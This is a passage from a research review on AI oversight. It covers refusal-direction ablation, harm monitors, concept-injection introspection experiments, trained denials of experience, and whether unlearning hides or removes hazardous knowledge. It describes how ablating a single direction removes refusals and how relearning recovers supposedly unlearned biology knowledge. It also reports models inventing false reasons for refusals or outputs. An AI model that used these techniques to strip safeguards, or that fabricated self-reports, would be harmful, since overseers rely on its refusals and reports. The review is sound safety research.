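Copying more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. A single direction for harmfulness accounted for 33% of the effect on refusal, at least as much as all sixteen moral directions. OLMo's refusals thus seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm, even though its activations contain much richer moral information, which its judgments use. The refusal figures come from only 42 pairs of requests, and a direct comparison of the two effects was too imprecise to show that they differ.

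At an earlier layer in Llama, moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Llama's refusals may draw on the same information as its moral judgments, which would explain why ablating one damaged the other.

An overseer could use a probe for moral content in OLMo to show that the model can distinguish an honest plan from a dishonest one, but the probe would give little evidence of whether the model will refuse the dishonest one.

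### More than one way to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as an incomplete question or a request for something they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts covering different kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Ablating the direction for safety refusals largely removed those refusals, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories. The directions also share a substantial common component, so a single direction can describe much of refusal, but not all of it.

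When Joad and colleagues steered models along these directions instead of ablating them, nearly every direction increased refusals by a similar amount, but the explanations differed. Some directions produced the explanation that the model wasn't human, and others that the request was illegal or that the model didn't understand. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have been wrong about why the model refused, because the researchers had caused the refusals by steering. As in the yoga example, a model can generate a fluent reason that has little to do with the request.

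Even in one model, removing the same direction in different ways can have different results. The ablation in the table stopped all of OLMo's refusals. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo's activations in a more limited way, and refusals rose from 62 to 78 of 100 harmful requests. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly accepted 17. Random directions changed none of its decisions, so the refusal direction did affect refusals, but removing it did not consistently reduce them.

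Reasoning models fit the single-direction account less well, and refusal is harder to separate from general ability in them. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated refusal directions in four reasoning models. The models complied with more harmful requests, but less reliably than ordinary chat models had, and their scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30%.

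One reason may be that the decision forms partly in the written reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each piece. When they held the reasoning constant, whether the model refused became much more predictable, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B it was almost fully predictable. In one smaller model, opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite decisions. Changing what such a model writes can change whether it refuses, so its written reasoning is a poor example of output that developers can remove without affecting the process behind it.

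Reblitz-Richardson's attempts on GPT-OSS-20B support the same conclusion. A direction computed at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals, and one computed at the end of the reasoning reversed none. A third, averaged over the reasoning, eliminated 88%, but only because the model's text became incoherent. A drop in refusals is therefore misleading unless someone also checks that the model still writes coherently.

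### Side effects on truthfulness

Ablation can affect answers that have no obvious connection to refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that most ability scores barely changed, but accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In four of their models, it fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A later experiment on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters tested whether the model had lost the information or only become less likely to give it. A probe distinguished true statements from false ones 87.3% of the time before ablation and 86.7% after. The model preferred the true answer to the false one on 49.9% of questions before ablation and 46.3% after. When the model wrote its own answers, the share containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6%.

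Llama showed a smaller effect of the same kind, and Gemma showed none. The experiment used only one ablation per model and a single benchmark, so the size of the effect is uncertain and its cause is unknown. Still, an auditor can't assume that ablation changes only a model's refusals, especially since it can also alter what models report about their own internal states.

### Detecting harm without relying on refusals

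The earlier likelihood-ratio analysis of mentions of tampering also applies to refusals. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones on similar themes. A refusal was therefore about nine times as likely when the request was harmful. Compliance was about eleven times as likely when the request was harmless, which made it good evidence of harmlessness. If ablation removes every refusal, the model complies with harmful and harmless requests alike, so an overseer can no longer use compliance to distinguish them.

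The same model showed the opposite failure when Zhang and colleagues presented the requests in an unusual encoding, refusing 99% of the harmful ones and 99% of the harmless ones. It would have scored almost perfectly on a safety test that used only harmful requests, although its refusals no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues withdrew their attempt to explain this loss with probes, so it is unclear whether the model still recognized harm internally.

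An internal monitor can detect harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built one, called Latent Guard, from a model's own harmfulness signal. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. Latent Guard also kept working after fine-tuning taught the model to comply.

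On plain requests, however, the text classifiers did better. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, Llorente-Saguer's probe caught an average of 79.7% of harmful requests and Latent Guard caught 57.6%, while the text classifiers Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard caught 93.2% and 99.6%. All the requests were single English messages written with no attempt to evade detection.

Refusal is an easy case for internal monitoring because the evidence of harm is in the user's message. A model that processes the message will probably represent that evidence, but an overseer can also read it without looking inside the model, which is why text classifiers can do so well. A hidden goal or an intention to tamper with a test may not appear in the prompt. Internal monitoring would be more valuable in such cases, but its success with harmful requests is only weak evidence that it would work for them.

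Refusal ablation removes one direction and leaves the rest of the model working as before, so it puts no pressure on the model to hide what it recognizes. Even the fine-tuning in Zhao and colleagues' experiment only rewarded compliance, which the model could learn without changing how it represented harm. Training a model against the monitor itself would put pressure on that representation to change. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that instead ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that a model is more likely to refuse when it recognizes harm. If that works, whether a model refuses would be better evidence of whether it has recognized harm.

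## Whether a model's reports about itself carry information

Suppressing a model's reports weakens oversight only to the extent that those reports carry information. For reports about test tampering, researchers can estimate how informative they are by comparing what a model writes with what it did. Reports about a model's internal state are harder to check because usually nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can create a known answer by changing a model's activations and then asking whether it detects a change. Some models' answers carry information, though often less than their activations do, and training strongly affects how much of that information they report.

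### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this method, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To build a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In a new conversation, he steered the model with this vector at one layer, trying various strengths. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.

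Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials, at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models claimed to detect one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept. This order matters because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread, and the model could then infer from its own text that something was odd.

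The rest of a successful answer may be invented. Opus 4.1 described one injection as "overly intense", and the experiment provides no way to check that description. The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses to an injection suggested that the model had noticed it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles an incident investigation. He inserted a random word as a model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the word's vector into the model's activations before the reply, the model more often answered that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier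 internal state, as an investigator would want, but its explanation was false.

### A default answer of "No"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, worked out how an open model comes to report that a concept has been injected. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers. At strength 4, the model reported an injection in about 38% of the trials that had one and in none of those that didn't. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63.

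The researchers broke each layer's computation down into features, which are components that respond to particular patterns. They found two groups that together produce the answer:

- **Evidence carriers** lie mostly in the layers just after the injection and number in the hundreds of thousands. Each responds more strongly as the activations move further in its own preferred direction. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geological terms when the injected word is "granite", and others to interjections and changes of topic.
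- **Gates** lie in later layers and push the model toward answering "No". They are most active when nobody has injected anything. The evidence carriers turn them down, and if the gates become quiet enough, the model can answer "Yes".

To test this account, the researchers left the injection in place but reset the gates to the values they have without one. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into an ordinary one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate. The features that pushed most directly toward "Yes" made no measurable difference, so the model seems to output "Yes" mainly when something switches off its default "No".

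Resetting the gates removed the report but left most of the information. When the researchers started the model's reply with an admission that it had detected a thought, it still named the right concept in 46.2% of trials, down from 57.7%. Even an ordinary denial can contain traces of the concept, which an auditor who recorded only the "No" would miss. For example, after an injection of "mirrors", Gemma denied detecting anything and then remarked on the limits of self-perception.

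### Where the default comes from

The base version of Gemma, before chat training, claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers carried almost no information about whether an injection had occurred. To find out when this changes, Macar and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from successive stages of training. The model still gave many false alarms after it was trained to imitate example answers, but almost none after direct preference optimization.

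The researchers then repeated this stage themselves with 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers, changing one thing at a time. The table shows how much more often the model reported an injection when there was one than when there wasn't.

| Training | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prefer the better answer in each pair | +14.4 |
| Prefer one of the two at random | +0.6 |
| Prefer the worse answer | −21.8 |
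| Imitate the better answers, without comparison | −13.5 |

The subject of the pairs mattered much less. The difference was still 11.5 points without any safety examples, and 14.9 with only multilingual examples. The effect evidently did not depend on examples of an AI denying that it has thoughts. It is unknown why comparing answers has this effect.

These results complicate the evidence view. If a model says "Yes" 40% of the time whether or not that is the right answer, its "Yes" carries no information, so training it to say "No" more often can make its reports more informative. But this training also removes many true reports along with the false ones.

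### What refusal ablation does to the reports

Macar and colleagues suspected that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having internal states. They used directional ablation to remove Gemma's refusal direction, then repeated the experiment at strength 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Correct reports became about six times as common, and some false ones appeared.

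| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Says "Yes" when there is an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Says "Yes" when there is none | 0% | 7.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "Yes" | Very high | 8.7 |
| Likelihood ratio of a "No" | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Chance of an injection after a "Yes", starting from 50% | Close to 100% | 90% |
| Chance of an injection after a "No", starting from 50% | 47% | 28% |

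The ratio for a "No" is (1 − 0.108) / (1 − 0) ≈ 0.89 before ablation and (1 − 0.638) / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 0.39 afterwards. The original model's denials therefore carried almost no information, though its rare affirmations were reliable. Guan and colleagues' monitorability score rises from 0.11 to 0.59 after ablation.

An overseer would sometimes prefer the original model to the ablated one. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 contains an injection. Per 1,000 conversations, the ablated model would raise about 73 false alarms and 0.6 true ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its reports would be correct. The original model would catch only about one injection in nine, but its reports would be worth investigating. An auditor with a specific suspicion about one model would find the ablated version more useful, because its denials are informative.

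The original model's lack of false alarms also depends on the prompt. It raised none when prompts numbered the trial from 1 to 10, but when the prompt said "Trial 30", Gemma reliably claimed to detect a thought about apples. Even a false alarm rate of 0.5% would reduce the likelihood ratio of a "Yes" to about 22. How much a "No" counts as evidence depends on the setting too. At strength 4, where the original model detected about 38% of injections, a "No" had a likelihood ratio of about 0.62.

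The effect of ablation appeared in four other open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, although in OLMo it was negligible on average at strength 2. Removing random directions of the same size mostly gave no improvement. It remains unclear how the refusal direction holds back these reports. The gates still work after ablation, and the refusal direction is almost perpendicular to the main direction that separates detected concepts from undetected ones.

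Macar and colleagues also got more reports by adding a single constant vector to the activations at one layer. They trained the vector on 400 concepts with the correct answers. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. Gemma could therefore have missed fewer injections while still giving reliable affirmations. But the vector was trained only for this kind of report, and the researchers warn that similar methods could make a model's self-reports more convincing without making them more accurate.

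### Signals that do not reach the answer

Researchers had to alter Gemma to get better reports from it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) needed only a different prompt. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped before asking about the injection. They had also written the model's earlier reply in advance, so it could not be reacting to an ongoing disturbance or to odd text of its own. Any detection had to rely on what the model had stored from the first part.

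When asked directly, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% otherwise. Without changing the model's weights, the researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a language model could have access to its earlier states. The probability of a "Yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% otherwise. The likelihood ratio for a "Yes" therefore rose from 1.5 to about 50, and the ratio for a "No" fell from 0.999 to about 0.61.

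The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into the model's own vocabulary. Injected and ordinary runs began to differ around layer 48 of 64. The difference peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "Yes" approached 100% after an injection, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training after the base stage may have taught the model to suppress such claims, but they did not test this. Other possible explanations are that the original training data contains few such claims, or that the model defaults to "No" on unfamiliar questions.

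An auditor could not just add the same document to every prompt, because in Llama-3.3-70B it reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Explaining the mechanism was not essential even in the Qwen model, where the best result, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, combined with meaningless filler text. A poor answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has nothing to report.

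These experiments also matter for auditors who steer a model to stop it from recognizing tests. If the model can detect the steering, the steering itself could become a sign that it is being tested.

Ferrara found a larger gap between what probes could detect in the activations and what the models reported. Most of his interventions did not add a recognizable concept; some scaled the activations at one layer up or down. In the two models he tested most thoroughly, the models' answers about whether anything had changed gave an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs. The data rule out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points. A probe at the altered layer was right 95.8% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, and probes a few layers later made no errors on 48 test cases.

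Training could overcome the difficulty of putting information from activations into words. Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report when some of its activations had been replaced with a random vector. In a test with new vectors, the fine-tuned copy correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered runs. The original model almost always answered that nothing had changed, but it reported lower confidence when something had. Its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647, so it carried a little information that the answers lacked.

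Ferrara's results are compatible with those from Claude and Gemma, because his models had at most 15 billion parameters and he mostly made different kinds of changes. A probe also has an advantage over a model that hasn't been trained for the task, because it learns from labeled examples what the change looks like. Still, an overseer who relied on these models' answers would have learned nothing about changes that were easy to detect in their activations.

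### What else a "Yes" could mean

Injecting a vector might make a model say "Yes" simply by making it less certain. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this idea on 14 open models. Let *d* be the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If these are the only possible answers, then

P("Yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

In these models, injection tended to move *d* toward zero, whatever the question. If it halves *d*, a model that starts at −2 on the question about injected thoughts goes from a 12% chance of saying "Yes" to 27%. On whether the Earth is flat, the model might start at −12, and its chance of saying "Yes" would rise from 0.0006% to about 0.25%. Lindsey had checked that injection did not produce more "Yes" answers to unrelated questions, but a check that counts answers could easily miss a rise that small.

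Averaged over the 14 models, injection moved *d* no further on the question about injected thoughts than on factual questions. Individual models differed widely, with Qwen-1.7B reacting much more to the question about thoughts and OLMo-7B much more to the factual ones. The models were also asked about one concept, such as oceans, while a very different one, such as masquerades, was injected. No model said "Yes" significantly more readily when the concepts matched. A "Yes" from these models indicates at most that something has happened, and they may name the right concept only because the vector still makes that word more likely.

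But uncertainty can't fully explain the results from Gemma. Pulling *d* toward zero can never make "Yes" more likely than "No", yet Gemma reported 55 concepts at least 90% of the time. The gates also explain more specifically what changes its answer. A vector that is still acting can't easily explain Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results, because they removed it before asking. Their model's middle and late layers contained information about which of nine concepts they had injected, and the researchers read it from the numbers of a shuffled list rather than from the words. But the injected concept could have persisted in the model's stored activations without the model recognizing it as injected. The layers contained the most information about the concept under a prompt for which detection was no better than chance.

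Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection, that models may be detecting anything unusual rather than changes to their internal states. They added trials with normal activations but a strange prompt, such as one telling the model it was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B could tell injected trials from ordinary ones, but they also labeled many of the strange prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "strange prompt" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell strange prompts from injections. Llama mostly chose "injection", and Gemma mostly chose "nothing".

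Every computation in a language model uses internal states, but Singh and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for one that represents those states as its own. They argue that Macar and colleagues' circuit could be an ordinary anomaly detector.

A model's report can help an overseer even if it doesn't distinguish altered activations from a strange prompt. Suppose a model says "Yes" in 40% of runs with altered activations, 40% of runs with a strange prompt, and no ordinary runs. A "Yes" rules out an ordinary run but leaves the relative odds of the other two explanations unchanged. The overseer can then look at the prompt to decide between them.

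The objection matters more for the self-reports auditors care about most, such as reports of hidden goals. If a model can detect only what is unusual for it, it may miss a hidden goal that training has made a normal part of how it works. Success at detecting injected words would then be weak evidence that the model could report such a goal.

Separate evidence suggests that models can report what training has taught them. Betley and colleagues (2025), cited by Macar and colleagues, fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code. The models could then say that the code they wrote was insecure, although nobody had trained them to say so. An auditor can check a report like this against the code.

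### Trained denial of experience

No such check exists for a model's statements about whether it is conscious or has feelings. Developers often train models to deny both, and researchers disagree about how much information these denials carry. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how common the denials are in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. In each conversation, the model chose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then described what its thinking had been like. The model denied having preferences at the start of 11.4% of conversations and denied having experiences at the end of 18.0%.

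A few models accounted for many of these denials. Of the 115 models, 84 denied having preferences or experiences in at most a quarter of conversations at each stage. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family did so 82% to 95% of the time. Kimi-K2.5 did so in 2.5% of conversations at the first stage and in all of them at the last. The final questions came with a summary of recent research on introspection, which may have encouraged some models to describe experiences they would otherwise have denied.

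Berg and colleagues (2025) investigated why models deny having experiences by changing the models' internal features. Šekrst (2026) reports in *Who Put the I in AI?* that suppressing features related to deception and role-play made models claim experiences almost every time, while strengthening the same features brought back the usual disclaimers. Berg and colleagues suggest that the models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences, rather than when they claim them.

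Šekrst favors an explanation that Berg and colleagues acknowledge is possible, that models draw on human writing to produce claims of experience, without representing this as a performance. Šekrst makes a broader objection to a related experiment, in which Kim and colleagues (2026) steered models along a direction built from the difference between claims and denials of consciousness, and the models' self-reports changed accordingly. In Šekrst's view, this shows only that the reports depend on that direction. For the reports to be evidence of experience, the direction would also have to depend on whether the model has experiences, and steering can't show that.

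This objection to steering is weaker against concept injection. Macar and colleagues also changed a model's reports by changing an internal direction, but they knew which trials had an injection. They could therefore show that ablation made the answers depend more closely on whether there was an injection, rather than just making "Yes" more common. But nobody has a set of models known to have experiences and another known to lack them, so no one can calculate a likelihood ratio for a claim or denial of experience.

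Šekrst counted phrases in training data to find where the denials come from. "As an AI language model" does not occur in the Pile, a large collection of text used to train base models, and occurs about 0.3 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection. It occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the example conversations used to turn the OLMo 2 base model into an assistant. Developers choose such examples deliberately, so the phrase mainly reflects what they wanted the model to say.

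In Šekrst's study, a small OLMo 2 chat model's answers about itself changed with the prompt. It said no in 23 of 25 attempts when asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When it had to answer in one word without hedging, it said no 15 times and yes 9 times. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with details such as river walks and birdsong. Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained claims. The models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger models may be more consistent, but consistency could also be a product of training.

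If these answers carry no information about experience, a developer who restricts them removes no evidence about it. The restriction is then a concern only if it also affects reports on other subjects.

### Whether denial spoils other self-reports

DeTure claims that a model taught to misrepresent its own states "cannot be trusted to self-report accurately on anything else". DeTure bases this on research into emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior has broad effects. For example, after researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions. DeTure expects the effects of training a model to make false denials to spread in the same way.

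The link between trained denial and unreliable reports about other things, such as test tampering, is a hypothesis, because neither the survey nor Šekrst's experiments test it. The survey measures how often models deny having preferences or experiences, but does not compare those rates with the accuracy of their other reports. Šekrst explicitly declines to go as far as DeTure.

The analogy also assumes that the denials are false, or at least that the model represents them as false. Writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user is harmful, but a model that denies being conscious may be telling the truth. DeTure's case is stronger for preferences, because researchers can observe whether a model that says it has none still chooses consistently between options. Berg and colleagues' results would support the analogy if the features they found mark the denials as deceptive, but Šekrst disputes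 that interpretation.

The experiments with injected concepts provide some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. Ablating the refusal direction made Gemma give many more correct reports, so something models learn in order to refuse harmful requests can also suppress accurate statements about their internal states. Macar and colleagues cite a related finding by Rivera and Africa (2026) that fine-tuning models to report steering weakened their refusals. However, OLMo's reports of injections became informative during preference training, and Šekrst found that the same kind of training suppressed claims of consciousness in a smaller OLMo model. At least in this family, training that suppresses such claims doesn't seem to make all other self-reports worse.

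A direct test would train one copy of a model to deny having experiences and another on the same number of neutral answers. Researchers would then ask both copies questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether there had been an injection, what earlier fine-tuning had taught the model, and whether it had tampered with a test. They would need to count both missed cases and false alarms. If the denying copy missed more cases than the other but gave no more false alarms, it would have become more reluctant to report, and a better prompt might restore the reports, as it did in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model. If it made more errors of both kinds, the training would have made the reports themselves less accurate, which is closer to what DeTure fears.

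## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it

A model that says it doesn't know how to do something dangerous may lack the knowledge, or it may only have learned to withhold it. Developers use unlearning to make a trained model actually lose the knowledge. They start with a forget set of examples of what the model should lose and a retain set of examples of what it should keep. If unlearning works, the depth view is right about dangerous knowledge. The methods researchers tested in 2024 mostly left the knowledge in the weights, where brief further training could bring it back. Some newer methods come much closer to removing it.

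### How to make a model forget

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the training text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, which makes the unwanted text less probable. This soon damages the rest of the model, so gradient difference also keeps the loss low on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a variant that treats the unwanted text as the worse answer in a preference comparison.

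Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's activations on unwanted text. It minimizes

average over the forget set of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c u*‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

Here *h*(*t*) is the activation vector at a chosen layer when the model processes token *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is the original model's vector at the same point. The vector *u* is a random direction, and *c* sets how far along it the activations should go. The first term pushes the activations toward the same meaningless vector on all unwanted text. The second term keeps them close to their original values on other text, and α sets the weight of this term. A smaller α makes the model forget more but also damages it more.

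Developers can also train a new network from scratch, either on data with the unwanted material filtered out or by distillation, in which the new network learns to imitate an existing model's outputs. If the existing model already behaves as though it had forgotten the unwanted knowledge, the new network is never exposed to it.

Some methods called unlearning only train the model to answer "I don't know", which changes what it expresses. RMU changes the model's internal representations by scrambling the activations at one layer. But facts are stored in weights, and RMU may leave most of those weights unchanged.

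### Telling removal from hiding

Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge with the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. After unlearning, a model would be expected to score near 25% whether the method had removed the knowledge or hidden it well, so the score alone can't distinguish the two.

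A relearning test can show whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it, because a model should recover hidden knowledge much faster than it could learn it from nothing. But training on the unlearned material also teaches it to the model, so a model that recovers quickly might just have learned the material again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when a treaty was signed doesn't help with the year of an earthquake, so the retraining can't teach the model the remaining facts. It can only undo a general tendency to withhold them, so any improvement on the test must come from information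 that was still in the weights.

The paper also defines removal precisely. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead, complete unlearning would leave weights that differed only by chance.

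After Llama 3 8B had unlearned knowledge from its original training, retraining brought it back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods, which were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The 88% somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing also earns points. Suppose the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one returns to 53%, which is a recovery of 88%. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, and that would count as a recovery of 42%. Measured above guessing, the unlearned model has regained 28 of 35 points, or 80%. This still means that unlearning left most of the knowledge in the model.

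Stronger unlearning can evidently damage a model badly and still leave much of the targeted knowledge in place. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge.

They also checked the test on a model that had to still contain the knowledge after unlearning. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and the relearning test brought it back to 83%.

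Facts that a model had recently learned through fine-tuning were easier to remove. For invented birthdays taught this way, recovery was below 35% for two of the three methods, close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse. Researchers usually create model organisms by fine-tuning, so success at removing an implanted behavior may overstate how easily a developer could remove one that emerged during the original training.

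Failing the test is strong evidence that a method only hides knowledge. Passing it is weaker evidence of removal, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also needs facts that don't overlap, so it can't be used for a general skill such as programming.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning differs fundamentally from training a model to refuse. They compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on the WMDP biology questions. They tested relearning with ten examples from the retain set, which doesn't cover the hazardous material.

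| | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Hazardous biology after relearning test | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

RMU did the least damage to general knowledge and was the easiest to reverse, even easier than refusal training. Ten unrelated examples can't have taught the model over a thousand answers about hazardous biology, so it must still have had that knowledge after unlearning.

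The team also compared the RMU model's activations with the original model's and removed one direction per layer, much as in refusal ablation. Accuracy returned to 64.7% with no change to the weights. A few dozen directions can't store that many answers either, so the answers must have been in the weights. This suggests that RMU had added something that interfered with the model's use of the knowledge.

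### Same outputs, different weights

Perhaps these methods failed because the resulting models didn't behave enough like a model that had never learned the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by making the match nearly perfect. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students' outputs became almost indistinguishable from the oracle's.

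The researchers then trained all three models on Korean. The student that started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle, which had no earlier training on Korean. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the models were supposed to be able to add and subtract but not multiply or divide.

This is a serious problem for anyone who judges unlearning by a model's output. The two students would give an auditor practically the same answers to any question like those in the training data, including questions about their own knowledge, yet only one had a hidden ability. An auditor would find it by retraining the models but not by questioning them alone.

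The fresh student didn't inherit the ability, so training a fresh model on another model's outputs could be a remedy. Developers rarely have an oracle to copy, but Lee and colleagues found that a model treated with ordinary unlearning could often take its place. The unlearned model relearned the ability quickly, while a fresh student trained on its outputs relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student was less resistant to relearning when the initial unlearning had worked badly. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep, and its student was less resistant than the others.

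Training a network from scratch is expensive, so the paper proposes a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β *N*

where *N* is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old network to discard. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage gave more resistance to relearning and cost more to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, where filtering needs labels for all of it.

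UNDO made a 2-billion-parameter Google model more resistant on the WMDP questions but lowered its general knowledge by 4.88 points on average, a balance similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to limited training, since they repaired the model with text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. A large developer could use more. Many already distill their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning before that step would add little cost.

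### What ordinary unlearning leaves behind

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, examined neurons in unlearned models to see why knowledge comes back. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the effect that a small change in that activation would have on the probability of the forgotten answer. Neurons with positive scores support the answer, and those with negative scores suppress it. After unlearning, the supporting neurons mostly kept their influence, although removing the knowledge should have weakened them. Other neurons began to suppress the answer. Further training can disrupt these suppressing neurons, which brings the answer back.

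The researchers' own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty whenever unlearning increases the influence of neurons that suppress knowledge. They tested it on facts about celebrities, using questions that the unlearned models had all got wrong. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 48% of the other questions correctly if the unlearning had used gradient difference, 53% if it had used RMU and 15% if it had used SSIUU. The figure for NPO, which has no such penalty, was 18%, so SSIUU's advantage over the best existing method was small. A Qwen model unlearned with SSIUU answered 5% correctly in the same test, but 29% when it was retrained on three tenths of the facts.

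Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a geometric explanation. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions, which many texts share, and a little along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly moves activations along the few dominant directions, and relearning moves them back. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction *k* is about

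1 − exp(−*b* σ*ₖ*² *T*)

where σ*ₖ*² is how much the activations vary along that direction, *T* is the amount of relearning and *b* is a constant. Suppose relearning has gone on long enough to reverse 95% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would have reversed only 3%, and it would need a hundred times as much training to catch up.

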